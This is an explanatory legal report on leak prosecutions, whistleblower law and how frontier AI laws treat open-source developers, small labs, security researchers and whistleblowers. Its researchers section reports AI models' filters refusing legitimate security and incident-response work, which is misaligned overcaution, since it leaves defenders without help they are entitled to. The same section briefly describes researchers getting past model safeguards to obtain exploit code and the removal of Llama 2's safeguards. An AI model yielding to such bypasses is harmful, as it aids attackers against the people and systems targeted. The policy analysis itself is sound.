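For decades the government rarely used this provision against leaks to the press. In 1971 it charged Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had given newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A judge dismissed the case two years later because of government misconduct, including a burglary at the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist. In 1984 Samuel Morison, a naval intelligence analyst, sent a British defence magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. He argued that Congress had aimed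 the Act only at spies. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 1988 because the statute covered anyone who disclosed such material to an unauthorised person. Sundowner, the employer in *Oncale*, lost for much the same reason in 1998.

Leak prosecutions under the Espionage Act became more common after 2009. The Obama administration charged eight people, more than all earlier administrations combined. The increase came because digital records had made leakers easier to find and officials had become more willing to prosecute them, not because Congress had changed the law.

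A good motive is no defence because of how courts interpret "willfully". Prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the disclosure was unlawful, but not that the defendant wished to harm the country. If the information was passed on by word of mouth rather than in a document, they must also prove that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country, but still not that the defendant intended harm. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about the agency's use of waterboarding, argued that the government had to prove he meant harm. A judge ruled against him in 2012, and he pleaded guilty under a separate law to revealing a colleague's identity.

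Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst, leaked documents about American drone strikes because he thought the public should know how many bystanders they killed. He pleaded guilty in 2021 and received 45 months in prison. A judge may consider motive when choosing a sentence, but the defendant has already been convicted by then.

The government has a strong argument for this rule. If a good motive were a defence, any official with access to secrets could decide alone which ones to publish, and a trial over that decision might expose more secrets. Some leakers also disclose much more than they need to. Chelsea Manning, an army analyst who wanted to expose the conduct of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, gave WikiLeaks about 700,000 documents, many of them routine reports and diplomatic cables.

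The argument is weaker when an insider has already tried official channels. Thomas Drake, a senior official at the National Security Agency, complained about waste and illegal surveillance to his superiors, the Defense Department's inspector general and congressional staff before he contacted a reporter. In 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies, five of them under the Espionage Act. They dropped those charges shortly before trial, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law at issue in *Van Buren*. He avoided prison, but he had lost his career and spent most of his savings.

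Because so many officials talk to reporters, prosecutors can also choose whom to charge from a large group. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, gave his biographer notebooks that contained highly classified information and then lied about it to the FBI. In 2015 the government let him plead guilty to a misdemeanour, and he received probation and a fine.

The Espionage Act covers only national defence information, so it poses little risk to most employees of AI companies. But an engineer who gave a newspaper documents about a dangerous flaw in a military AI system could face the same charge as Hale, even if the warning was accurate.

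### Sarbanes-Oxley in its first years

Prosecutors used the obstruction clauses of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act against people far removed from corporate fraud, such as Yates and Fischer. The Act also forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report suspected fraud, but officials and judges often read that section narrowly, so some of the employees Congress meant to protect got no help from it.

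On paper the law favours the employee. A whistleblower first complains to the Labor Department and can then appeal to an administrative judge. If the department takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision, the whistleblower can go to federal court. The employee only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

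In a 2007 study of decisions from the law's first three years, the legal scholar Richard Moberly found that employees won only 3.6 per cent of cases at the first stage and 6.5 per cent of appeals to administrative judges. These rates do not show how many complaints deserved to succeed, and some employees with good cases may have settled early. But Moberly also found that officials often rejected complaints without deciding why the employee had lost the job. They ruled instead that the employee had missed the deadline, which was then only 90 days, or that the law did not cover the employer or the misconduct reported.

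### Who counts as a whistleblower

The type of employer was the issue in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014). Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang worked for private companies that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. They said their employers had retaliated against them for raising concerns, including about how the funds reported their costs. The funds counted as public companies but, like most mutual funds, had no employees of their own. An appeals court held that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protected only a public company's own employees, which would have left everyone who did the funds' daily work unprotected.

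The Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three. The Act bars a public company, or a "contractor" of one, from retaliating against "an employee". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg read this to include the contractor's own staff. She pointed out that Congress was reacting to Enron, whose outside accountants and lawyers had been in a good position to notice the fraud. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that this reading could reach absurdly far. The Act also bars a public company's employees from retaliating, so a babysitter might be able to sue a parent who worked for such a company.

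Ginsburg's attention to Congress's purpose helped Lawson and Zang, but in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) she wrote for a unanimous Court that the law's definition of a whistleblower ruled out a similar argument. Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, told senior managers that he suspected breaches of securities law, and the company dismissed him. He sued under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to court. But the Act defines a whistleblower as someone who reports "to the Commission", meaning the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Somers had not contacted. He had also missed the deadline for a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley.

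Somers and the government argued that this result made little sense because another clause of Dodd-Frank protected disclosures that people often make inside a company. The Court answered that the clause still helped employees who reported both internally and to the SEC. *Digital Realty* gives a cautious employee good reason to go to the SEC before telling a manager, although companies usually prefer to hear about problems first. Whistleblower clauses in frontier AI laws also depend on who counts as an employee and whom that person tells.

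### Proof of retaliation

Trevor Murray wrote research reports on mortgage securities for the bank UBS, and SEC rules required him to certify the reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders at the bank were pressing him to make the reports more favourable to their business. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, saying it was cutting costs. In 2017 a jury awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent", a phrase that does not appear in the statute.

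In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. Sotomayor wrote that an employee need not prove that the employer was hostile, because the "contributing factor" test already sets out what the employee must show. Direct evidence of a manager's motives is rare, so the appeals court's rule could have defeated many sound claims.

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court, which threw out the verdict again in February 2025, 13 years after Murray lost his job, and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him, and the appeals court thought this made his case too easy to prove.

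## What the AI laws say about open-source developers and small labs

Somers lost his case because a definition included the words "to the Commission". Definitions also determine whom frontier AI laws cover, and the most important one for open-source developers and small labs is "frontier developer". Anyone outside that definition has almost no duties under these laws, however dangerous their model is.

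### The definitions

The American laws share much of their wording. Illinois used California's SB 53 as a model for its law, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Both laws apply the 10^26 FLOP threshold to a "foundation model", a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that computing power used for later fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model to a new purpose) counts toward the threshold.

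The table compares SB 53 with New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), Connecticut's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced in July.

| Law | Frontier model | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP | Person who has trained or begun training one, and who has used or intends to use that much compute on it | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, including affiliates |
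| New York RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same | Person who trains or begins training one "using computing power that meets" the threshold | Same |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Not defined | Person doing business in the state who trains or intends to train a foundation model and "in doing so" uses or intends to use more than 10^26 FLOP | Same |
| July FRONTIER Act | Same as California | Entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained or begun training one, using compute that meets the threshold | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months, including affiliates |

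Connecticut's act mentions frontier models without defining them. As Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* explains, the compute test is in the act's definition of a frontier developer. The omission matters little because the act's frontier provisions only protect whistleblowers. A small lab in Connecticut has to tell its safety staff about their rights and avoid policies that punish them for speaking up. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and the state can also recover its legal costs if it wins.

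### Duties without penalties

In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold must still produce transparency reports and incident reports. New York's transparency report has seven items, including the model's languages, its intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A developer can include these items in a model card, the technical summary that many developers publish anyway. The developer must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

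However, the main penalty clauses in the California and New York laws, and in the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill, apply only to large frontier developers. A small lab that never publishes its report breaks the law, but the attorney general cannot seek a fine under these clauses. This limit protects small labs from direct enforcement much better than a sponsor's assurance would.

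The protection has gaps, because state attorneys general could still pursue small labs under general business laws. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice, and courts have long counted violations of other statutes as unlawful practices. New York's attorney general can ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly acting illegally, and the RAISE Act preserves existing remedies. A small lab could reasonably argue that legislators who wrote penalties only for large developers meant to spare the rest, but it would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument.

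New York also has a badly drafted penalty clause. Large frontier developers must file a statement of who owns them and pay a share of the new office's costs. The penalty for failing to do so applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. On its own, the clause could cover a small company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, with fines of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The better reading limits it to large developers, because nobody else has to file the statement. The section's heading also mentions only large frontier developers, and Ginsburg relied on a heading similarly in *Yates*. But the office that would impose the fines also writes the rules, so it would be the first to interpret the clause. The engrossed Illinois bill contains the same wording.

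The July FRONTIER Act would have been much harsher on small labs than the state laws it was meant to displace. Any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, could have owed up to $1 million for each violation of the bill's transparency or reporting rules, and each day would have counted as a separate violation.

### A small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model

Suppose a ten-person company downloads an open-weight model trained with 3×10^26 FLOP. The company uses another 10^22 FLOP, about 0.003 per cent of the original amount, to fine-tune the model for answering medical questions. The fine-tuned model is still a frontier model in California, New York and Illinois, because the compute count includes the original training, but that does not make the company a frontier developer.

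The company clearly does not meet the definitions in California and New York, which require that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The company has used one ten-thousandth of that amount. Connecticut's definition leads to the same result, though less clearly. It is based on how much compute a person uses in training a model, but adds that the figure includes compute for "original training", which most naturally means original training by the same person.

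The Illinois General Assembly left out California's words about how much computing power the person has used. A lawyer for the state could argue that fine-tuning is a kind of training and that the total compute behind the model exceeds 10^26 FLOP. The company could reply that "using computing power that meets" the threshold describes its own training, and that the act lists fine-tuning as a modification, separately from the "original training run". It might add that Illinois was following California, but a court might decide that Illinois left the words out on purpose, as the Supreme Court decided about the missing labour exemption in *Loewe*.

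The company's reading is still the more sensible one, because the alternative would make anyone who adapts a very large open model at home a frontier developer. Losing the argument in Illinois would also cost the company little, since the penalty clause does not apply to small developers. Losing could have ruined the company under the July FRONTIER Act, which had the same gap.

The federal bill's wording was also confusing. Its compute total included any "substantial modification" of an earlier model, but the bill defined that term as a change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, which takes no training compute.

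Counting only a person's own compute, as California does, would remove most of this uncertainty, but it would also leave a gap. A rich company could take someone else's frontier model, use 9×10^25 FLOP to train it further, and produce a far more capable system without becoming a frontier developer. If the original developer were abroad and ignored American law, the improved model might have no published safety framework. This gap becomes more serious as developers devote more of their compute to training after the original run.

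### A non-profit that trains and releases a frontier model

Suppose a non-profit uses donated money and computing time to train a model with 1.2×10^26 FLOP, then publishes the weights for free. The non-profit would be a frontier developer under the three main state laws and the July FRONTIER Act, and under Connecticut's act if it does business there. None of these laws exempts open-weight models or non-profits. New York's exemption for universities would not cover an independent non-profit.

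New York and Illinois define a "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert". This could cover volunteers who pool their computers to train a model without forming an organisation. The laws do not specify which volunteers would have to publish the transparency report.

A non-profit can also become a large frontier developer by accident. The state laws do not define "annual gross revenues", and accountants normally treat donations as revenue. A single gift of $600 million could push a non-profit above the revenue threshold for the following year. It would then need a full safety framework and could face the main penalties.

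The state laws mostly suit open-weight releases. They define deployment to include letting other people modify and copy a model. The duty to describe cybersecurity practices concerns only "unreleased model weights", so publishing weights does not breach it. A developer must report tampering with a model's weights, or a loss of control over the model, only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury.

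The July FRONTIER Act left out that injury condition. Its definition of a critical safety incident included any "unauthorized" modification of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control over the model. A developer who publishes weights gives up control of the copies, and someone who modifies a copy in breach of its licence is arguably acting without authorisation. On a literal reading, the non-profit would have had 72 hours to report each such breach it learned of. Officials would probably not insist on this, but the non-profit would depend on their discretion.

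The bill's emergency powers were also a poor fit for open models. An order suspending a frontier model would have extended to fine-tuned versions unless the order exempted them. It would have bound the developer and anyone who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with the developer. The non-profit could have taken down its own download page but could not have retrieved copies people had already downloaded. A platform hosting hundreds of fine-tuned versions might have removed them all to be safe, as GitHub did with Tornado Cash's code.

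### A well-funded lab with little revenue

A lab that has raised $3 billion but has no product on sale might train a model with 5×10^26 FLOP. One such lab, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything.

In California, New York and Illinois, the lab is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, so it may never have to publish anything if it keeps the model to itself. Only large developers must assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The revenue test therefore also protects a rich company with a very powerful model, a result few legislators can have intended.

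According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), the first version of New York's act classified developers as large based on their spending on compute instead of their revenue, so it would have treated this lab as a large developer.

The first version also counted some cheaper models as frontier models if they were made by distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the compute cost more than $5 million. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* also gives this figure. Small labs often use distillation, so dropping this rule removed a possible threat to them, though the $100 million spending test would already have exempted most of them.

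The July FRONTIER Act included a spending test, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan described the bill's higher tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures". But a developer also needed more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a lab without that revenue could spend $3 billion and still fall outside both higher tiers. The outcome might have depended on whether interest counted as revenue, which the bill did not specify. A lab with $2 billion of unspent money would receive $80 million a year at 4 per cent interest.

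A federal discussion draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, went further in protecting such labs. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it added a revenue threshold to the definition of a frontier developer itself. That would exempt most small labs from the law entirely, but it would also exempt a low-revenue lab with billions to spend. A test based on spending alone would separate the two better. Some scholars would go beyond this and regulate the whole company instead of starting from individual models.

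A small lab that has trained a frontier model can also become a large frontier developer when a big company buys it, because the revenue tests count affiliates' revenue. Affiliates are companies that control the lab, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A minority investor with no control over the lab is not an affiliate.

### The falling cost of 10^26 operations

Engineers estimate the compute needed to train a model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, an open-weight release from July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By this estimate, its training took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP, a little over a third of the American threshold.

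The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours it takes multiplied by the hourly price of a chip. The number of chip-hours is the run's total FLOP divided by the useful operations a chip performs in an hour. Nvidia's H100 can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in practice might reach 40 per cent of that, which is 4×10^14 a second or 1.44×10^18 an hour. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 69 million chip-hours and costs about $139 million at $2 an hour.

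The H100 dates from 2022. The table below adds the B200, a newer Nvidia chip that is a little over twice as fast. The B200 figures are based on a rental price of $4 an hour and the same 40 per cent efficiency. Rental prices vary widely, so the results are rough. The last column is based on costs halving every two years, about the rate the Center for a New American Security projects.

| Chip and number format | Useful operations per second | Price per hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost six years later |
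|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4×10^14 | $2 | $139 million | $17 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 9×10^14 | $4 | $123 million | $15 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 1.8×10^15 | $4 | $62 million | $8 million |

The laws count every integer or floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, but chips process 8-bit numbers faster than more precise ones. Switching to 8-bit numbers can therefore halve the cost of performing enough operations to count as a frontier developer, although efficiency may fall somewhat in practice. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in late 2024 that developers could train a leading model mostly in this format.

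These figures cover only a single successful training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, so a company that could barely afford the compute could not yet afford to develop such a model. A shortage of chips could also slow or reverse the fall in prices. Still, the number of these models seems fairly sure to grow. Crowell & Moring cite projections that models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP will increase from a handful in 2026 to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Large companies will make many of them, so the number of developers will grow more slowly.

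Few officials can change the thresholds themselves. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them. New York's office must include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2028, but nothing in the state's law expressly allows it to alter the thresholds by itself. The Illinois agency must include any recommended changes in its annual reports from 2029. Connecticut's act has no review process.

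Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce could have raised the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but never lowered them. The official would have had to review them at least every two years, taking account of cheaper hardware and better training methods. The official could not have extended the law to a small lab by lowering the thresholds, but the lab could still have come under it if the official failed to keep them up to date. The ban on lowering thresholds would also have kept the government from applying the law to a dangerous model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP unless Congress amended it.

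The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might require further legislation.

### Open-source models under EU law

The European Union's AI Act reaches much smaller developers. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training used more than 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold.

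Open-source developers are exempt from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights, along with information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts who may use it, or if the developer charges for it. This rules out many models that people call open. Llama 3.1's licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission.

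A developer loses the exemption if its model poses systemic risk. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will, but can argue that the model does not pose such a risk. A non-profit that trained an open model on the scale of Llama 3.1 today would have to meet the full EU requirements on risk assessment and incident reporting, but would not count as a frontier developer in California.

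The Commission can also classify a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of business users. None of the four state laws gives an official as much discretion over who is covered.

The case for withdrawing the exemption is that free copies of a dangerous model are no safer than paid access to it, and nobody can recall them. The objection is that the heavier duties are designed for developers who can monitor their models in use. An open-weight developer can test a model before release but cannot monitor it on other people's machines. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Fines must be proportionate, but the maximum could exceed several years' revenue for a small lab.

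EU guidance is clearer than Illinois law about people who modify models. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the modifier cannot find out how much compute trained the original, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant legal threshold. The ten-person company in the earlier example would need to use 10^26 FLOP to become a provider, and it used 10^22.

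A company that crosses the one-third threshold by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes, while one that crosses it by modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and the guidelines do not bind the EU's courts. But a developer can apply the test before starting work, without guessing what an official will think.

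### The dispute over SB 1047

In 2024, California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have exposed open-source developers to much more risk. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued developers who failed to do so.

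Opponents included Meta, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng. Their main worry about open source was that a developer would be responsible for what strangers did with modified copies of its model. In 2023, outside researchers removed the safeguards from the largest Llama 2 model for less than $200. Opponents argued that a cautious company would therefore keep its weights private, and Li warned that universities and small companies would then lose access to models they could not afford to build.

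Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, replied that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so startups and academics would have no duties under it. They also argued that negligence law already required companies to take reasonable care. They thought a developer should consider, before publishing a model's weights, whether removing its safeguards would let someone kill thousands of people.

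Legislators made several concessions. They limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control, which met critics' main objection to it. Under another change, anyone who spent at least $10 million and 3×10^25 FLOP on fine-tuning a covered model would become responsible for the new version. Legislators also dropped a proposed regulator and a rule requiring developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury.

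By the end of the debate, the claims that SB 1047 required an impossible shutdown or regulated ordinary startups were wrong. A much stronger objection was that the original developer could have been held responsible for modified copies of its model. Removing a model's safeguards might cost someone $200, far below the $10 million at which responsibility would have shifted to them. Whether that was a flaw depended on how much extra help an open model gave an attacker, and neither side had good evidence about models that did not yet exist.

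Governor Newsom's stated reason for vetoing the bill in September 2024 did little to reassure small developers. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

| Provision of SB 1047 | Later American laws and bills |
|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including from modified copies | Absent from all four state laws |
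| Ability to shut a model down | Absent from the state laws; the July FRONTIER Act let officials order a suspension |
| Annual audit | Absent in California, New York and Connecticut; required in Illinois from 2028 and in the July FRONTIER Act |
| Developer responsible for a fine-tuned model if fine-tuning cost at least $10 million | No cost test; California and New York count the person's own compute |
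| Identity checks on customers who rent enough computing power to train a covered model | Absent from the state laws |
| Training cost above $100 million | Replaced by revenue tests, which decide only who owes the heavier duties |

Most of these changes helped open-source developers, but the last one had a drawback for small labs, because the $100 million test would have exempted more of them as training became cheaper.

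## What the AI laws say about independent researchers and whistleblowers

Independent researchers and individual employees do not train frontier models by themselves, so compute and revenue thresholds affect them only indirectly. The laws affect researchers through how developers carry out their duties, while whistleblowers depend on a few clauses about who may report what, and to whom.

The ten state measures reviewed in disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* neither make researchers liable nor give them a safe harbour. Researchers therefore cannot break these laws, but they also cannot rely on them when a developer refuses a request or closes an account. The definition of catastrophic risk is the wording that matters most to researchers, because it sets out which uses of a model its developer should guard against.

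### Three definitions of a cyberattack

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner orders to find weaknesses before a criminal does. Suppose a hospital hires a two-person firm to test its network, and the contract lists the systems the firm may attack. The testers give the list to an AI agent built on a commercial frontier model and leave it running overnight. By morning the agent has broken into a server holding patient records and accidentally crashed it for ten minutes.

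The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025), which is still pending, lists "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" among the risks a large developer must manage. The bill does not define a cyberattack or mention permission. A cautious developer could read the phrase to include a security test that a hospital paid for, though most people would not call that a cyberattack. The words "assisted by" also cover a tester who does everything by hand and only asks a model to explain scan results.

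California, New York and Illinois use narrower wording, which requires the model itself to carry out the cyberattack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A tester who asks the model for advice is clearly outside this definition, but the overnight agent might fall within it because nobody was watching. The testers could argue that they supervised the agent by choosing its targets in advance. SB 53 defines neither "meaningful" nor "cyberattack", so either side could be right.

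The Connecticut General Assembly added its own definition, which requires the attacker to gain access "without authorization or in a manner that exceeds granted authorization" and to impair the integrity or availability of data or a system. The crash meets the second condition but not the first, because the hospital gave permission. The result would change if the agent strayed onto a server belonging to the hospital's billing company and crashed that instead.

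| Conduct | Michigan bill | California, New York, Illinois | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester works by hand and asks a model for advice | Arguably a cyberattack | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
| Agent works overnight within the contract | Arguably a cyberattack | Unclear | Outside the definition |
| Agent strays and crashes another company's server | Cyberattack | Probably inside the definition | Inside the definition |

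None of these tests would count as a catastrophic risk under any of the laws, because the harm is far too small. Michigan's bill sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice the figure in the other laws. The definitions matter only because developers use them to decide which model abilities to restrict.

Connecticut's wording has less effect for that purpose than it seems to. The act's frontier provisions only protect whistleblowers, as a section-by-section analysis by the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), confirms. The definition helps to decide which dangers an employee may report, so no developer has to design a filter around it. Disclose.io recommends the wording to other states, but incorrectly lists Connecticut among the states that require a published safety framework.

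### From a legal duty to a blocked request

Several steps connect a state law to a researcher's blocked request, and only some of them are in the statutes. The table uses California's law as an example.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it | Text of SB 53 |
| The framework must describe how the developer assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks | Text of SB 53 |
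| Those risks include some cyberattacks | Text of SB 53 |
| The developer treats hacking ability as something to restrict | Likely, but the developer sets its own risk thresholds |
| It restricts that ability with refusals and filters | The developer's choice, which federal guidance suggests |
| The filters also block legitimate work | Documented by researchers and developers |
| The law makes the filters stricter than they would otherwise be | Inference |

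The federal guidance is a January 2025 draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and compliance is voluntary. According to disclose.io, it suggests training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering requests, monitoring accounts, and giving "verified organizations and developers" earlier access than other users to a model's ability to find software flaws. NIST acknowledges that distinguishing security research from misuse can be difficult with these measures.

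There are two reasons to doubt the final inference. First, California's definition concerns attacks that a model carries out unsupervised, so it gives a developer little reason to refuse a tester who wants help reading a scan. A developer might still refuse, because the same knowledge would help an unsupervised agent. Second, the developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes any material change and the reason for it within 30 days. It could exempt authorised research, so that allowing it would not break the framework.

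Government pressure has led a developer to tighten its filters at least once, though not through a frontier AI law. On 12 June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards. They had got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company responded with a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The new filter also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

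Anthropic said the technique had produced only routine defensive work, which several weaker models could also do. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that experts feared developers would now remove abilities that defenders rely on.

The episode makes the inference about state laws more plausible, but their effect is probably smaller than the episode suggests. An order that forces a company to withdraw its newest product is a much stronger incentive than a possible $1 million fine. Anthropic had also made the filter on Fable 5 unusually strict before the government intervened, accepting that it would block many harmless requests.

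### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face staff who investigated the July 2026 intrusion had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Commercial models blocked their requests because the requests had to include the attacker's real commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running it on their own machines also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

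People drew different lessons from the episode. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argues that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models perform, and Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. But the company said in its own disclosure that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. The attacker was an AI agent, which is a good reason for developers to have such safeguards.

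The cause of the refusals is uncertain. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* blames the Trump administration, which it says made developers limit their models' hacking abilities before release. Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, so it is hard to tell whether the government had restricted them. Filters of this kind also predated the June dispute and most of the state laws. OpenAI began its verified-access programme in February 2026, and its *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that the company's automated monitors might affect security professionals.

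### Verified access and New York's university exemption

Developers have begun to relax these filters for people they trust. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams who pass identity checks. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for qualifying security professionals and acknowledged that the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". OpenAI followed in November with GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing software flaws. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes the model as having stricter safeguards against misuse.

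All three announcements came after SB 53 took effect, which is evidence against disclose.io's claim that the state laws give developers a reason never to loosen their filters. But each developer decides who qualifies, and no frontier AI law lets a rejected applicant appeal. A researcher with no employer or paying client may struggle to prove their work is legitimate, even under a programme that accepts individuals.

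New York's law exempts universities from the duties it places on developers. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* explains that the exemption also covers Empire AI, a public-private research consortium, and that California has no similar exemption. The exemption does not give researchers at these institutions a right to use a commercial model or test it without permission. It also does not help independent researchers who have not trained a frontier model, because they have no developer duties.

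Disclose.io worries more broadly that policymakers increasingly reserve trust for institutions. NIST's draft refers to verified organisations, and a pending New York bill would require large developers to hire outside verifiers, whom the state would accredit from 2029. Disclose.io acknowledges that accreditation would determine who checks a developer's compliance, not who may use its models. But a developer that needs a ready-made list of trustworthy outsiders might use the list of accredited verifiers.

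SB 53 gives outside researchers two small benefits. A developer can share a model with outsiders without first publishing a transparency report if the main purpose is evaluation, because the law does not count this as deployment. California's Office of Emergency Services must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, though it is only required to review those from developers. A developer could close a researcher's account for filing a report without breaking SB 53, because the law's ban on retaliation protects only employees.

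### What SB 53 gives whistleblowers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects a "covered employee", defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, a critical safety incident includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage, even if nobody is hurt. The definition therefore probably covers security staff who guard the weights as well as people who test models for dangerous abilities.

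A covered employee may report evidence that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on frameworks, transparency and incident reports, or that a catastrophic risk from the developer's activities puts the public in "specific and substantial danger". The danger need not involve a violation, which matters because SB 53 does not forbid developers to release dangerous models. In both cases the employee needs reasonable cause for the belief, but the belief need not be correct.

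The employee may report the problem to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. Unlike the Dodd-Frank rule in *Digital Realty*, this provision protects people who report only inside the company. It does not protect someone who talks to a journalist or posts a warning online.

A frontier developer of any size may not punish an employee for making a protected report or sign a contract that prevents one. An employee who sues need only show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, which is essentially the same burden of proof as under the Sarbanes-Oxley test in *Murray*.

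The remedies are strongest at the start of a case. A judge can order a developer to stop retaliating before any trial, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees. The order stays in force while the developer appeals. This could spare an employee a wait as long as Trevor Murray's. If the employee wins, the judge may order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees but does not have to. The section does not mention damages or back pay, although it preserves remedies under other state laws. The $1 million penalties available to the attorney general do not cover retaliation.

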